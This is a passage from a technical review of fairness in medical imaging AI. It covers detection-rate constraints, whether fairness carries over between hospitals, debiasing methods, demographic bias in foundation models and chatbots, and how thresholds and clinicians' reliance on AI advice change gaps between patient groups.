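$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a\} \ge k \quad \text{for every group } a$$

where $k$ is the lowest acceptable detection rate. Making the best-served group worse off does nothing to meet this condition. In a demonstration on census records, they raised the share of women whom a model selected until it matched the share of men, without lowering the men's share. This cost more accuracy than ordinary demographic parity. In a hospital, the equivalent cost would be more false alarms and more follow-up scans.

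In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) set minimum detection rates for classifiers of medical images, with as few as 60 sick patients in the smallest group. They trained 21 classifiers on top of one shared network, adjusted each to meet the minimum on images it had not been trained on, and combined their predictions by vote. They scored each method by averaging the best accuracy it could reach at each minimum rate from 50% to 100%. On one collection of skin photographs, their method scored 67.7%, compared with 51.3% for standard training. On another, it scored 71.1%, compared with 65.7%.

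Meeting the minimum on validation images does not guarantee meeting it on new patients, especially when the group is small. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, the detection rate on the validation images should be at least

$$k + z\sqrt{k(1-k)\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of sick people in the validation and test data, and $z$ is about 1.64 for 95% certainty. With 60 sick people in each set, a hospital would need to detect 84% of the cases in the validation images to be 95% certain of detecting 70% in the test images. With 600 in each, 74% would be enough. A hospital with little data on a group must therefore accept more false alarms in that group to give it the same guarantee.

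### Measures that reveal levelling down

The table shows the effects of four changes to a classifier that initially detects 90% of sick people in one group and 70% in another, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both. The figures for the lower threshold are assumed.

| Change | Sick people detected | Healthy people flagged | Gap in detection | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 70% | 10% / 10% | 20 points | 70% |
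| Coin tosses replace half of all predictions | 70% / 60% | 30% / 30% | 10 points | 60% |
| Random removal of positive results in the first group | 70% / 70% | 8% / 10% | 0 | 70% |
| Lower threshold for the second group | 90% / 90% | 10% / 30% | 0 | 90% |
| Everyone flagged | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0 | 100% |

The last three changes all leave the same gap in detection, although only lowering the threshold could be sensible. The lowest detection rate of any group shows the problem with the coin tosses, but it doesn't show the first group's loss in the third row, and it is highest when the classifier flags everyone. Zietlow and colleagues therefore prefer the accuracy of the worst-served group, which drops if a classifier flags too many healthy people. But that measure also doesn't show a loss in a better-served group unless that group becomes the worst-served.

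A developer can avoid these blind spots by reporting each group's true-positive and false-positive rates before and after the correction. Ferrante and Echeveste similarly recommend publishing the average and each group's performance alongside any gap. Each group's AUC is also useful because it shows whether the classifier has become worse at telling sick people from healthy ones. Changing the threshold doesn't affect AUC, but replacing predictions with coin tosses lowers it.

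A full set of rates is not enough to determine whether a group is worse off. If 10% of the second group are sick, the lower threshold raises the group's overall error rate from 12% to 28%. Under the no-harm criterion, this would be harm, although the classifier now misses a third as many of the group's sick people as before. If the disease is a treatable cancer and the follow-up test is safe, the group's members would probably prefer the lower threshold.

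## Whether fairness gained in one hospital carries over to another

A developer usually tests a correction on images from the hospital that supplied the training data. Other hospitals have different patients and X-ray machines, and their radiologists may describe the same picture differently. A classifier that detects disease equally often in women and men at the first hospital may therefore miss a larger share of cases in women than in men at another.

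In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Correcting for age, race or sex made the networks fairer on the Boston X-rays, but the fairest networks there were often not the fairest elsewhere.

### The networks and the hospitals

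The 3,456 networks cover every combination of four tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 choices of settings and three random seeds. Three of the tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart, and the fourth was to recognise X-rays with no finding. The attributes were age, race, sex, and race and sex together.

The researchers used standard training, resampling, GroupDRO and two kinds of adversarial training. One kind is meant to hide the attribute across all patients, and the other only among patients with the same label. The sixth method averages a network's parameters over many training steps, which tends to help on new data and does not use the attribute.

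| Collection | Location | Images | No finding | Fluid around the lungs | Aged 80 or over | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (training) | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% | 16.0% | 5.4% |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% | 0.9% | – |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | – | – | 0.9% | – |
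| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% | 22.6% | – |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% | 5.1% | – |

Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so every external result about race comes from Stanford.

The researchers measured fairness by underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defines as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy. This error can leave patients untreated when they most need treatment. For the three diseases, the fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the share of cases the network misses. For "no finding", it is the difference in the share of ill patients whom the network calls healthy. The researchers compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those aged 80 or over, Black patients with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men.

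### Fairness in Boston

With standard training, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. Yang and colleagues used a simple probe to measure how strongly each network encoded an attribute, such as age or sex. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. In the five combinations of task and attribute that the researchers highlight, the correlation ranged from 0.59 (collapsed lung and sex) to 0.82 ("no finding" and age).

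The researchers acknowledge that a correlation of this kind does not show that the networks used the attribute. A network with poorly chosen settings might both encode more of the attribute and treat groups less equally. Brown and colleagues ran a stronger test by varying how much a model encoded age. Unfairness rose and fell with the encoding in some cases but not in others.

Debiasing worked well in Boston. With standard training, the network's miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close this gap with about the same AUC, and the results were similar for AUC in the worst-served group. These results are better than those Zhang and colleagues had found two years earlier with penalties on X-ray classifiers. However, the later study selected the best trade-offs from a large number of trained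 networks, so its results reflect a thorough search rather than a typical attempt.

The fairer networks had other weaknesses. To measure calibration in group $a$, the researchers sorted patients into bins by score and compared the average score in each bin, $\bar{r}_{ab}$, with the share of patients who had the condition, $\bar{y}_{ab}$:

$$\text{ECE}_a = \sum_b \frac{n_{ab}}{n_a}\,\left|\bar{y}_{ab} - \bar{r}_{ab}\right|$$

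Here $n_{ab}$ is the number of patients in the bin and $n_a$ is the number in the group. This expected calibration error (ECE) is zero when the scores match the observed frequencies. For "no finding", networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in ECE between groups. The correlation between the two was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for race and sex together. Fairer networks also had lower average precision, which falls when healthy patients get high scores.

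Smaller gaps between groups can mean worse calibration. Suppose a certain shadow is four times as common in X-rays of people with an enlarged heart as in X-rays of other people, and 30% of old patients and 5% of young ones have the condition. An old patient with the shadow then has a 63% chance of an enlarged heart, and a young patient with it has a 17% chance. If a network's scores match these chances and it flags patients at a threshold of 30%, it flags only the old patient, so it misses a larger share of cases among the young. Giving both patients a score of 40% would treat them equally but overstate the young patient's risk and understate the old patient's. Some of the age gap in Boston may therefore have reflected real differences in risk rather than a shortcut.

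Yang and colleagues saw similar patterns in other kinds of images. For retinal disease, the share of missed cases differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, and the corrections again narrowed gaps with little loss in AUC. On skin images, the gaps were below two points before any correction.

### Fairness at other hospitals

Networks with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, whatever the task and attribute. Fairness was much less predictable. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98, so the fairest networks in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For detecting a collapsed lung, with race and sex combined as the attribute, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at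 Stanford.

The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in three more. A small gap in Boston was therefore a poor or misleading guide to fairness elsewhere in half the combinations, but it was of some use in the rest, so local fairness tests still have some value.

To find out where an external gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into parts. Let $e_w$ and $e_m$ be the error rates for women and men at the first hospital, and $e'_w$ and $e'_m$ the rates at the second. Then

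$$e'_w - e'_m = (e_w - e_m) + (e'_w - e_w) - (e'_m - e_m)$$

The gap between women's and men's error rates at a second hospital depends on the gap at the first hospital and on how much each group's error rate changes after the move. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any classifier. A developer who closes the original gap has therefore dealt with only one of the three quantities.

In one example, the researchers trained a network at Stanford, in the standard way, to recognise X-rays with no finding. At Stanford, it wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, this error rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men. These unequal increases account for nearly all of the 3.2-point gap between women and men in Boston.

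The same arithmetic explains how a negative correlation can arise. Suppose that a move to a second hospital raises the share of missed cases by 6 points for men and 1 point for women:

| | Missed at first hospital, men / women | Missed at second hospital, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal classifier | 15% / 15% | 21% / 16% |
| Unequal classifier | 12% / 17% | 18% / 18% |

The classifier that looked unfair at the first hospital would be the fairer choice at the second. No measurement at the first hospital could have shown this, because it depends on the second hospital's patients and machines, which the developer has not seen.

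#### Whether different disease rates explain the change

Disease rates vary widely between the hospitals, but this alone should not make error rates unequal, provided that sick patients look the same at both hospitals, healthy patients do too, and the threshold stays fixed. Parikh and colleagues checked this on tabular data. They trained a model so that its representations matched within each label, then tested it on populations in which positive labels became steadily rarer in one group. The equalized-odds gap fell from 5 to 3 points, while the demographic-parity gap grew from 1 to 32 points.

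When fairness fails to transfer, something must have changed between hospitals, such as how sick patients look in the images, how each hospital labels them or which threshold it uses. For most demographic groups, Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between hospitals in both disease rates and the images. They also rebalanced a test set so that disease was equally common in each combination of age and race, which narrowed some fairness gaps but left others large. They chose a separate threshold for each dataset, which can change a gap, so a hospital that kept the developer's threshold might see different results.

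### Choosing the network that encodes least

A developer often has many trained networks but no images from the hospitals that will use them. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight rules for using only Boston data to choose a network. They first discarded networks whose overall AUC was too far below that of the best network with standard training, then applied each rule to the rest and measured how fair the chosen network was in 42 external settings.

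A setting is one combination of hospital, task and attribute. For each of the 42 settings, the researchers also found the network with the smallest gap at that hospital, which a developer could not have identified in advance. They scored each rule by how much larger its chosen network's gap was than this smallest gap, averaged over all settings.

Choosing the network from which a probe could least accurately predict the attribute gave smaller gaps outside Boston, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. When the six training methods were compared using the fairest Boston network from each, adversarial training that hides the attribute across all patients had the smallest average gap outside Boston.

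This is the study's most useful result, because a developer can apply the rule without any outside data. But the evidence is weaker than the published p-value of less than $10^{-93}$ suggests. Comparing two sets of 42 results could not produce a p-value that small. The test seems to compare 1,000 resampled averages for each rule, and a p-value calculated this way keeps shrinking as researchers draw more resamples. The 42 settings also overlap heavily, since they come from five image collections and reuse the same patients for several tasks. Stanford accounts for 16 of them, including the only eight that involve race. The rule therefore has fairly broad support for age and sex, but its support for race comes from a single transfer from Boston to Stanford.

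### Why less encoding might help

The simplest explanation is that networks which encode less about a person's race, sex or age are less able to use it as a shortcut. If a disease is more common among older patients in Boston, a network can improve its score there by relying on age, but doing so will cause errors at a hospital where the link is weaker. This fits Jones and colleagues' argument that removing such information can work without doing harm only when the link is absent where the model is used.

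Parikh and colleagues suspect instead that adversarial training helps by restricting the network in general, because it removed so little information about sex in their experiments. They argue that removing this information successfully would have caused new errors wherever a disease is more common in one group.

Two further results from their experiments support this. The first compares the same two kinds of adversarial training that Yang and colleagues used. Probes recovered sex with an AUC of about 0.95 after either kind, but the equalized-odds gaps differed. When the adversary worked across all patients, the gap was 3 points for edema and 4 points for an enlarged heart. When it worked within labels, the gaps were 7 and 8 points. Repeated runs varied by about 2 to 4 points, so the comparison is rough, but networks that encode sex about equally can evidently differ in fairness.

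In their trial of many methods, Parikh and colleagues also compressed the representation of a network with standard training by passing it through a narrower layer, without training it to hide any information. The probe's AUC for sex fell from 0.96 to between 0.55 and 0.80, depending on the version, while the AUC for edema fell only from 0.840 to 0.833. Choosing the network that encodes sex least may therefore just mean choosing the most compressed one, which might do better at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to sex.

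The X-rays in these experiments all came from Stanford, and the training and test patients had the same disease rates, so the experiments could not show whether either kind of network stays fair elsewhere. The Boston study also provides some evidence for the shortcut explanation, because parameter averaging, a general way of improving a network, did not match adversarial training outside Boston. The comparison is not decisive, though, because parameter averaging restricts a network differently from an adversary.

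Part of the disagreement may come from the probes. Yang and colleagues used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features, much as the last layer of a network does. Parikh and colleagues also used more flexible probes, which in some cases recovered sex when a linear probe did no better than chance. If the information survives in a form that the last layer cannot easily use, removal may have disabled the shortcut even though a flexible probe can still recover the information.

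Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

| Experiment | Expected result if the gain comes from less use of the attribute | Expected result if the gain comes from general restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Compress some networks without mentioning the attribute and train others against an adversary, match them on AUC, and test both at new hospitals | Adversarial training gives smaller gaps | Both give similar gaps |
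| Compare hospitals where the link between attribute and disease is the same as in the training data with hospitals where it differs | The gain is largest where the link differs most | The gain does not depend on the link |
| Raise and lower the encoding of one attribute, as Brown and colleagues did, and test every copy at new hospitals | The external gap follows the encoding | The external gap changes little, or changes for all attributes alike |

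The Boston study may already contain the data for the second comparison, since the researchers know how common each disease is in each group at each hospital.

If general restriction is enough, developers can make networks fairer without collecting anyone's race, and they can protect groups that nobody thought to record. If the gain depends on the attribute, they need labels for it. Until this is known, the Boston results and the advice of Parikh and colleagues to encode no more than necessary both support choosing the network that encodes least among those that are accurate and fair enough.

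### Distorting the images

Some corrections do not need attribute labels. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried to make demographic cues harder to learn by distorting chest X-rays from the same Boston collection. They rotated the images by up to 90 degrees, slanted and shrank them, and applied a fisheye effect that bends the image around a random point. The networks had to recognise ten findings.

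Developers can distort the X-rays during training or afterwards. To do it afterwards, the developer leaves the network unchanged, runs it on 12 distorted versions of each new X-ray and averages the predictions. A hospital could do this with a finished product that it cannot retrain. The table gives the gap between groups, averaged over the ten findings, with gaps in error rates in percentage points.

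| Gap | No distortion | In training | In use | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate by race | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Error rate by age | 20.8 | 17.9 | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| Error rate by sex | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| AUC by race | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| AUC by age | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.112 |
| AUC by sex | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

Wang and colleagues describe the first three changes from distorted training images as reductions of 5%, 14% and 22%. The changes are small in absolute terms and well within the margin of error. The 95% interval for the race gap, for example, was 1.0 to 10.0 points before and 0.7 to 9.7 points after. With distorted training images, the gaps in AUC between age groups and between the sexes also grew, and the average AUC for the findings themselves fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

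These results do not fit well with the idea that hiding an attribute narrows the error gap. The researchers trained separate networks to recognise race and sex, to test how well the distortion hid them. The AUC for recognising Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826, while the AUC for sex fell only from 0.992 to 0.986. Yet the error gap shrank by only 5% for race, compared with 22% for sex. If hiding the attribute were the main cause, the gap for race should have shrunk more than the gap for sex. Perhaps the distortion helped for the same general reasons as the random augmentation that Tan and colleagues tested, though differences this small could also be due to chance.

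The effects looked larger on brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. Training on distorted scans cut the gap in error rates from 27.3 to 12.8 points between age groups and from 25.8 to 17.8 points between men and women. But the collection included only 272 people, and the test set had only 243 scans, so a few patients could account for much of the change.

### Differences in how hospitals take X-rays

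The way a technician takes an X-ray can also act as a cue. In the usual chest X-ray, the beam passes through a standing patient from back to front. When a patient is too ill to stand, the technician often takes the picture at the bedside with the beam going from front to back, which makes the heart look larger.

*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) examined 112,104 X-rays from the NIH collection. Front-to-back X-rays were more likely to show common abnormalities, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. This held in every age group and both sexes, and after adjustment for other recorded differences between patients. The difference is probably still partly due to how ill the patients were.

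A network can use the direction of the X-ray beam, which often differs in bedside X-rays, as a sign of disease. Suppose one hospital takes bedside X-rays mainly of its oldest patients, while another takes them of everyone in its emergency department. A network that learned this cue at the first hospital would produce more false alarms among young patients at the second, even if it never used age. Removing information about age would not necessarily fix this.

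Such cues are easier to deal with than race or sex. Hospitals normally record the direction of the beam, so a developer can balance the training data by direction and compare errors between directions. The correction also does not require hiding anything about the patient's body that a doctor might need.

### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on a very large dataset and then adapt to many tasks. Results so far suggest that size and variety do not guarantee fairness in these models, although training on data from many hospitals might help them transfer better than a network trained at a single site.

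According to the Radiological Society of North America, an early study by a team led by Ben Glocker compared a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States with a model the team had built. The comparison used 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. The features that the foundation model used to detect disease differed significantly between the sexes and between racial groups. The study covers only one foundation model, so it is weak evidence about such models in general.

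*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a more capable kind of model, which learns from both images and text and can look for diseases it was not specifically trained to recognise. On five chest X-ray collections from several countries, the model's fairness gaps were consistently larger than those of qualified radiologists. It underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients, and Black women in particular. The gaps also appeared for diseases that were new to the model.

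The comparison with radiologists rules out one explanation for the model's gaps. If a disease were harder to see in women, the radiologists should have missed it more often in women too. Their smaller gaps suggest that the X-rays contained enough information for more equal results. The model also encoded race and other attributes far more strongly than radiologists could recognise them, but this does not show that the encoding caused the gaps.

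General-purpose chatbots allow a more direct test, because a researcher can change only what the model is told about a patient. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases, presenting each case with eight combinations of race and sex, and collected 123,552 answers.

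With a basic prompt, the models' accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups in ten comparisons. Asking the models for several answers and taking the most common one reduced this to four, and telling them to reason step by step left none. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts, so the improvement does not seem to come from lowering accuracy for the groups that had done better.

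Black patients accounted for four of the ten cases in which a racial group had significantly lower accuracy. With four groups, an even split would give two or three, so this alone is weak evidence that Black patients were particularly disadvantaged. Some differences may have been due to chance, given the number of comparisons. A patient's stated race can be medically relevant because some diseases are more common in some groups, but a model that changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one because of race has given it too much weight. Developers have since released newer versions of all three models, and a prompt that worked on the older versions may not work on the newer ones.

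### What a new hospital has to measure

A hospital with enough images can avoid part of the problem by training its own model, as Haoran Zhang, a lead author of the Boston study, advises in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. The gaps it measures will then reflect its own patients and machines, though the gaps may change when the patients or machines do.

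A hospital that buys a model needs to test it on local patients. The developer may not have tested it outside the hospitals that supplied its training data, because the US Food and Drug Administration does not require external validation, as Yang and colleagues point out. They recommend that hospitals keep monitoring both the model's performance in each group and patients' outcomes.

Even a large hospital may find this difficult. Suppose a classifier wrongly calls about 20% of ill patients healthy, and the hospital wants to measure the gap between women and men to within 3.2 points, the size of the gap that appeared between Stanford and Boston. For a 95% margin of error that small, it needs roughly

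$$n = 2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.032}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}200$$

ill patients of each sex, all with reliable diagnoses. For the same precision on the gap between Black and white patients, it needs about 1,200 ill Black patients. If Black patients make up 5.4% of the ill, as they do of all patients in the Stanford collection, the hospital must collect diagnoses for about 22,000 ill people before it has enough. It could manage with fewer Black patients if it had many more white ones, but even then it would need about 600.

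## How thresholds and human reviewers change the effect of a fairer model

A classifier may perform equally well for every group at the hospital that uses it and still lead to unequal decisions. This can happen when the hospital applies a threshold to the scores, when it runs out of follow-up places, or when doctors overrule the classifier more often for some patients than others.

### Equal AUC, unequal errors

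*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians saw scores from 0 to 100 for three possible causes of respiratory failure. The researchers had adjusted the scores so that 50 marked a positive diagnosis for each cause. Whether such a threshold treats two groups alike depends on how high each group's scores are. A group's AUC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order in which the classifier ranks the group's members. If a developer subtracted ten points from every woman's score, the AUC for women would stay the same, but fewer women would reach 50.

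Suppose that sick men score 60 on average and healthy men 40, while sick women average 50 and healthy women 30. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The AUC is 0.92 for both sexes. At a threshold of 50, the classifier detects 84% of sick men but only 50% of sick women, and it wrongly flags 16% of healthy men and 2% of healthy women. A threshold of 40 for women would remove both differences, but the hospital would have to record each patient's sex and accept that the same score leads to different treatment.

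Sometimes separate thresholds don't solve the problem either. Suppose half of the sick older patients have unmistakable signs of disease, and the other half look just like healthy people. Among younger patients, half of the healthy ones are unmistakably healthy, and the other half look just like the sick. The AUC is 0.75 for both age groups. If the hospital sets each group's threshold to wrongly flag 10% of healthy people, it detects 55% of the sick older patients and 20% of the sick younger ones. Unless the hospital flags everyone or no one, both error rates match across the groups at only one pair of thresholds, where it wrongly flags a third of the healthy people in each group.

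Debiasing can shift a model's risk scores. When Parikh and colleagues trained X-ray networks to hide patients' sex, the networks overestimated women's risk of edema and underestimated men's. A hospital that used such a network and kept its old threshold would probably flag more women and fewer men than it intended.

### When places are limited

A hospital may not have enough scanners or specialists to follow up everyone above the threshold. If it starts with the highest scores and stops when it runs out of appointments, the effective threshold depends on how many people score highly.

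In the earlier bell-curve example, 100 of the 1,000 men and 100 of the 1,000 women are sick. A developer corrects the model so that women's scores have the same distribution as men's.

| Model | People followed up | Sick men found | Sick women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, threshold of 50 | 297 | 84 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Corrected, threshold of 50 | 454 | 84 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Corrected, only 297 places | 297 | 73 of 100 | 73 of 100 |

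With enough places, the correction helps women without harming men. With only 297 places, the threshold rises to about 54, and the hospital misses 11 more sick men than before. Women get the places that men lose, and the hospital finds 12 more sick people overall, so this isn't levelling down. A developer who tested the model at a fixed threshold would have seen only the second row.

The no-harm criterion would not detect the men's loss, because the higher threshold also spares about 67 healthy men an unnecessary follow-up and so lowers the error rate for men overall.

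### When a doctor can overrule the model

If a doctor makes the final diagnosis, its accuracy depends partly on how often the doctor follows the model. Let $m$ be the model's accuracy, $h$ the doctor's accuracy without it, and $a$ the share of cases in which the doctor adopts the model's answer, regardless of whether it is right. The final accuracy is

$$a\,m + (1-a)\,h$$

Suppose that a model is right 70% of the time for patients with light skin and for patients with dark skin. Doctors alone are right 40% of the time for light skin and 36% for dark skin. They adopt the model's answer in 80% of cases with light skin and 60% of cases with dark skin. Then

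$$\text{light skin: } 0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.640$$

$$\text{dark skin: } 0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.564$$

Both groups get better diagnoses, but the gap grows from 4 points to 7.6, even though the model is equally accurate for both. If doctors had adopted its answer 80% of the time for both groups, the gap would have shrunk to 0.8 points. In this example, the gap grows whenever doctors adopt the model's answer in fewer than about 71% of cases with dark skin.

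A more accurate model can widen the accuracy gap between patients with light and dark skin. If the model's accuracy rises from 70% to 90% for both groups and doctors don't change their habits, their final decisions are 80.0% accurate for light skin and 68.4% for dark skin, a gap of 11.6 points.

Real doctors have some ability to recognise bad advice. Advice changes the result only if the doctor and the model disagree and one of them is right, so the change in accuracy is

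$$c \times \Pr(\text{doctor wrong, model right}) \;-\; w \times \Pr(\text{doctor right, model wrong})$$

Here $c$ is how often the doctor switches to the model's answer when switching would correct a mistake, and $w$ is how often the doctor switches when switching would introduce one. Both rates can differ between groups of patients, and a developer cannot measure either by testing the model alone.

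### Equally accurate advice across skin tones

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, ran an experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries. The doctors saw photographs from a set of 364 covering 46 skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses per photograph. If the deep learning system's suggestion differed from theirs, they could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to the list or ignore it.

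The aid came in two versions. The weaker one was a real network that, on the eight diseases that made up most of the set, was right for 58% of the images of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin. To make the stronger version, the researchers replaced 65% of the network's wrong answers with right ones, which raised these figures to 82% and 84%. Neither version was made by removing a spurious correlation, so the experiment tests only how a model that is already about equally accurate on dark and light skin affects doctors' diagnoses.

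Without the aid, dermatologists listed the right disease in 38% of cases and generalists in 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. On the eight main diseases, the weaker aid raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for generalists.

But the generalists' gap between light and dark skin widened by five points, from about three to about eight (p = 0.008, which corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9 points). The gap also widened by five points when the right disease could be anywhere on the list, but the 95% interval for that result reaches almost to zero (p = 0.048). Among dermatologists, the gap did not widen significantly.

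Groh and colleagues suggest that the aid prompted doctors to consider diseases they could not rule out, and that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. When the aid was wrong, generalists gave up a correct leading diagnosis for its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. The wider gap therefore probably came from correct suggestions that they adopted less often for dark skin. (The 2% is less reassuring than it sounds, because generalists had few correct diagnoses to give up.)

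The layout of the screen affected accuracy about as much as the quality of the aid. When the button that made the aid's suggestion the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, doctors chose it nine percentage points less often. The accuracy of their leading diagnoses was also lower, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 points for generalists. The stronger aid improved accuracy by 8 points over the weaker one. Groh and colleagues found no significant effect of the layout on the gap between skin tones.

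A wrong diagnosis does less harm if the doctor asks for a second opinion. Generalists said they would refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist 4.4 percentage points more often than patients with light skin, which may make up for some of their lower accuracy on dark skin. However, for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare and potentially life-threatening cancer, both generalists and dermatologists said they would biopsy dark skin less often. The doctors made these choices before they saw the aid's suggestion, so we don't know whether the suggestion would have changed their choices.

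### Other aids and other reviewers

Studies of other aids have found smaller changes, and in one case the gap narrowed. In *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool* (2022), Way, Gupta and colleagues had 20 primary-care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners diagnose skin conditions from 1,047 past cases, with or without an aid. The researchers measured the gap between the best-served and worst-served racial and ethnic groups of patients.

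In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain. They were randomly assigned to see either a white man or a Black woman, played by actors reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the case and could change each answer after getting advice from the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 gave written advice rather than classifying images, but the random assignment makes the comparison between groups unusually free of confounding.

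In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the whole path from debiasing to diagnosis. They trained a network to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, and used adversarial training to balance its performance across skin tones. Its accuracy then differed by 2.1 points between light and dark skin. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each judged 12 photographs with and without its advice. In the second, 153 primary-care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases with help from another network, whose accuracy differed by 5.6 points.

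The table shows accuracy and the gap between groups before and after advice. For Groh and colleagues, it gives the generalists' results with the weaker aid.

| Study | Reviewers | Patients compared by | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way and colleagues | Primary-care physicians | Race and ethnicity | 48% → 58% | 5.3 → 6.6 |
| Way and colleagues | Nurse practitioners | Race and ethnicity | 46% → 58% | 5.2 → 6.0 |
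| Groh and colleagues | Generalists | Skin tone | 13% → 22% | about 3 → about 8 |
| Goh and colleagues | Physicians | White man or Black woman | 47% → 65% (man), 63% → 80% (woman) | 16 → 15 |
| Xu and colleagues | General public | Skin tone | 70% → 76% | 3.2 → 1.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | Primary-care physicians | Skin tone | 12% → 33% | 4.5 → 2.7 |

Advice made all these reviewers more accurate, but only the generalists in Groh and colleagues' study showed a clear change in the accuracy gap between groups. In Way and colleagues' study, with or without the aid, the differences between groups were small and uncertain, and Black patients had the most accurate diagnoses on average.

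In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians made fewer errors with the Black woman than with the white man even before they received advice. If they had followed equally good advice equally often for both patients, their accuracy should have risen more for the white man, because there were more errors to correct. But it rose by about 18 points for both. This may be due to chance, since the trial used a single case and had 25 physicians per patient. It could also easily have missed a moderate change in the gap between the patients.

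The narrower gaps in Xu and colleagues' experiments are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the public's gap ran from 0.9 to 5.7 points without advice and from −0.7 to 4.1 points with it. The experiments also cannot show that debiasing narrowed the gap, because nobody received advice from a network that had not been debiased. Any model that is equally accurate for both groups narrows the gap if people follow its advice equally often for each group.

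Xu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the 2024 study, think the results differ because of the quality of the aid. They report that generalists' gap in that study narrowed with the stronger aid and widened with the weaker one. This is plausible, but accuracy can't be the only reason, since a better model widens the gap if doctors follow it less often for dark skin. Doctors may also trust a stronger aid more. In the 2024 study, they learned the right answer after each case, so they could see how often the aid was right. When both aids gave the same suggestion for an image, generalists changed their list in 61% of cases with the stronger aid and 54% with the weaker one. If that extra trust extended to patients with dark skin, it could have narrowed the gap.

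There is little other evidence to settle the matter. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 16 studies that compared the accuracy of doctors or medical students on darker and lighter skin. Only the study by Groh and colleagues tested AI advice. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two, but the review rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. None of the studies took place where most patients have darker skin. Doctors in those places might have a different accuracy gap between skin tones before they receive AI advice, and might follow the advice differently.

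### Advice from a model that relies on a shortcut

An earlier experiment suggests that hospitals can't rely on doctors to notice when a model uses a shortcut, so it still matters whether developers remove it. Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan led the experiment, which was published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed real cases of respiratory failure. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

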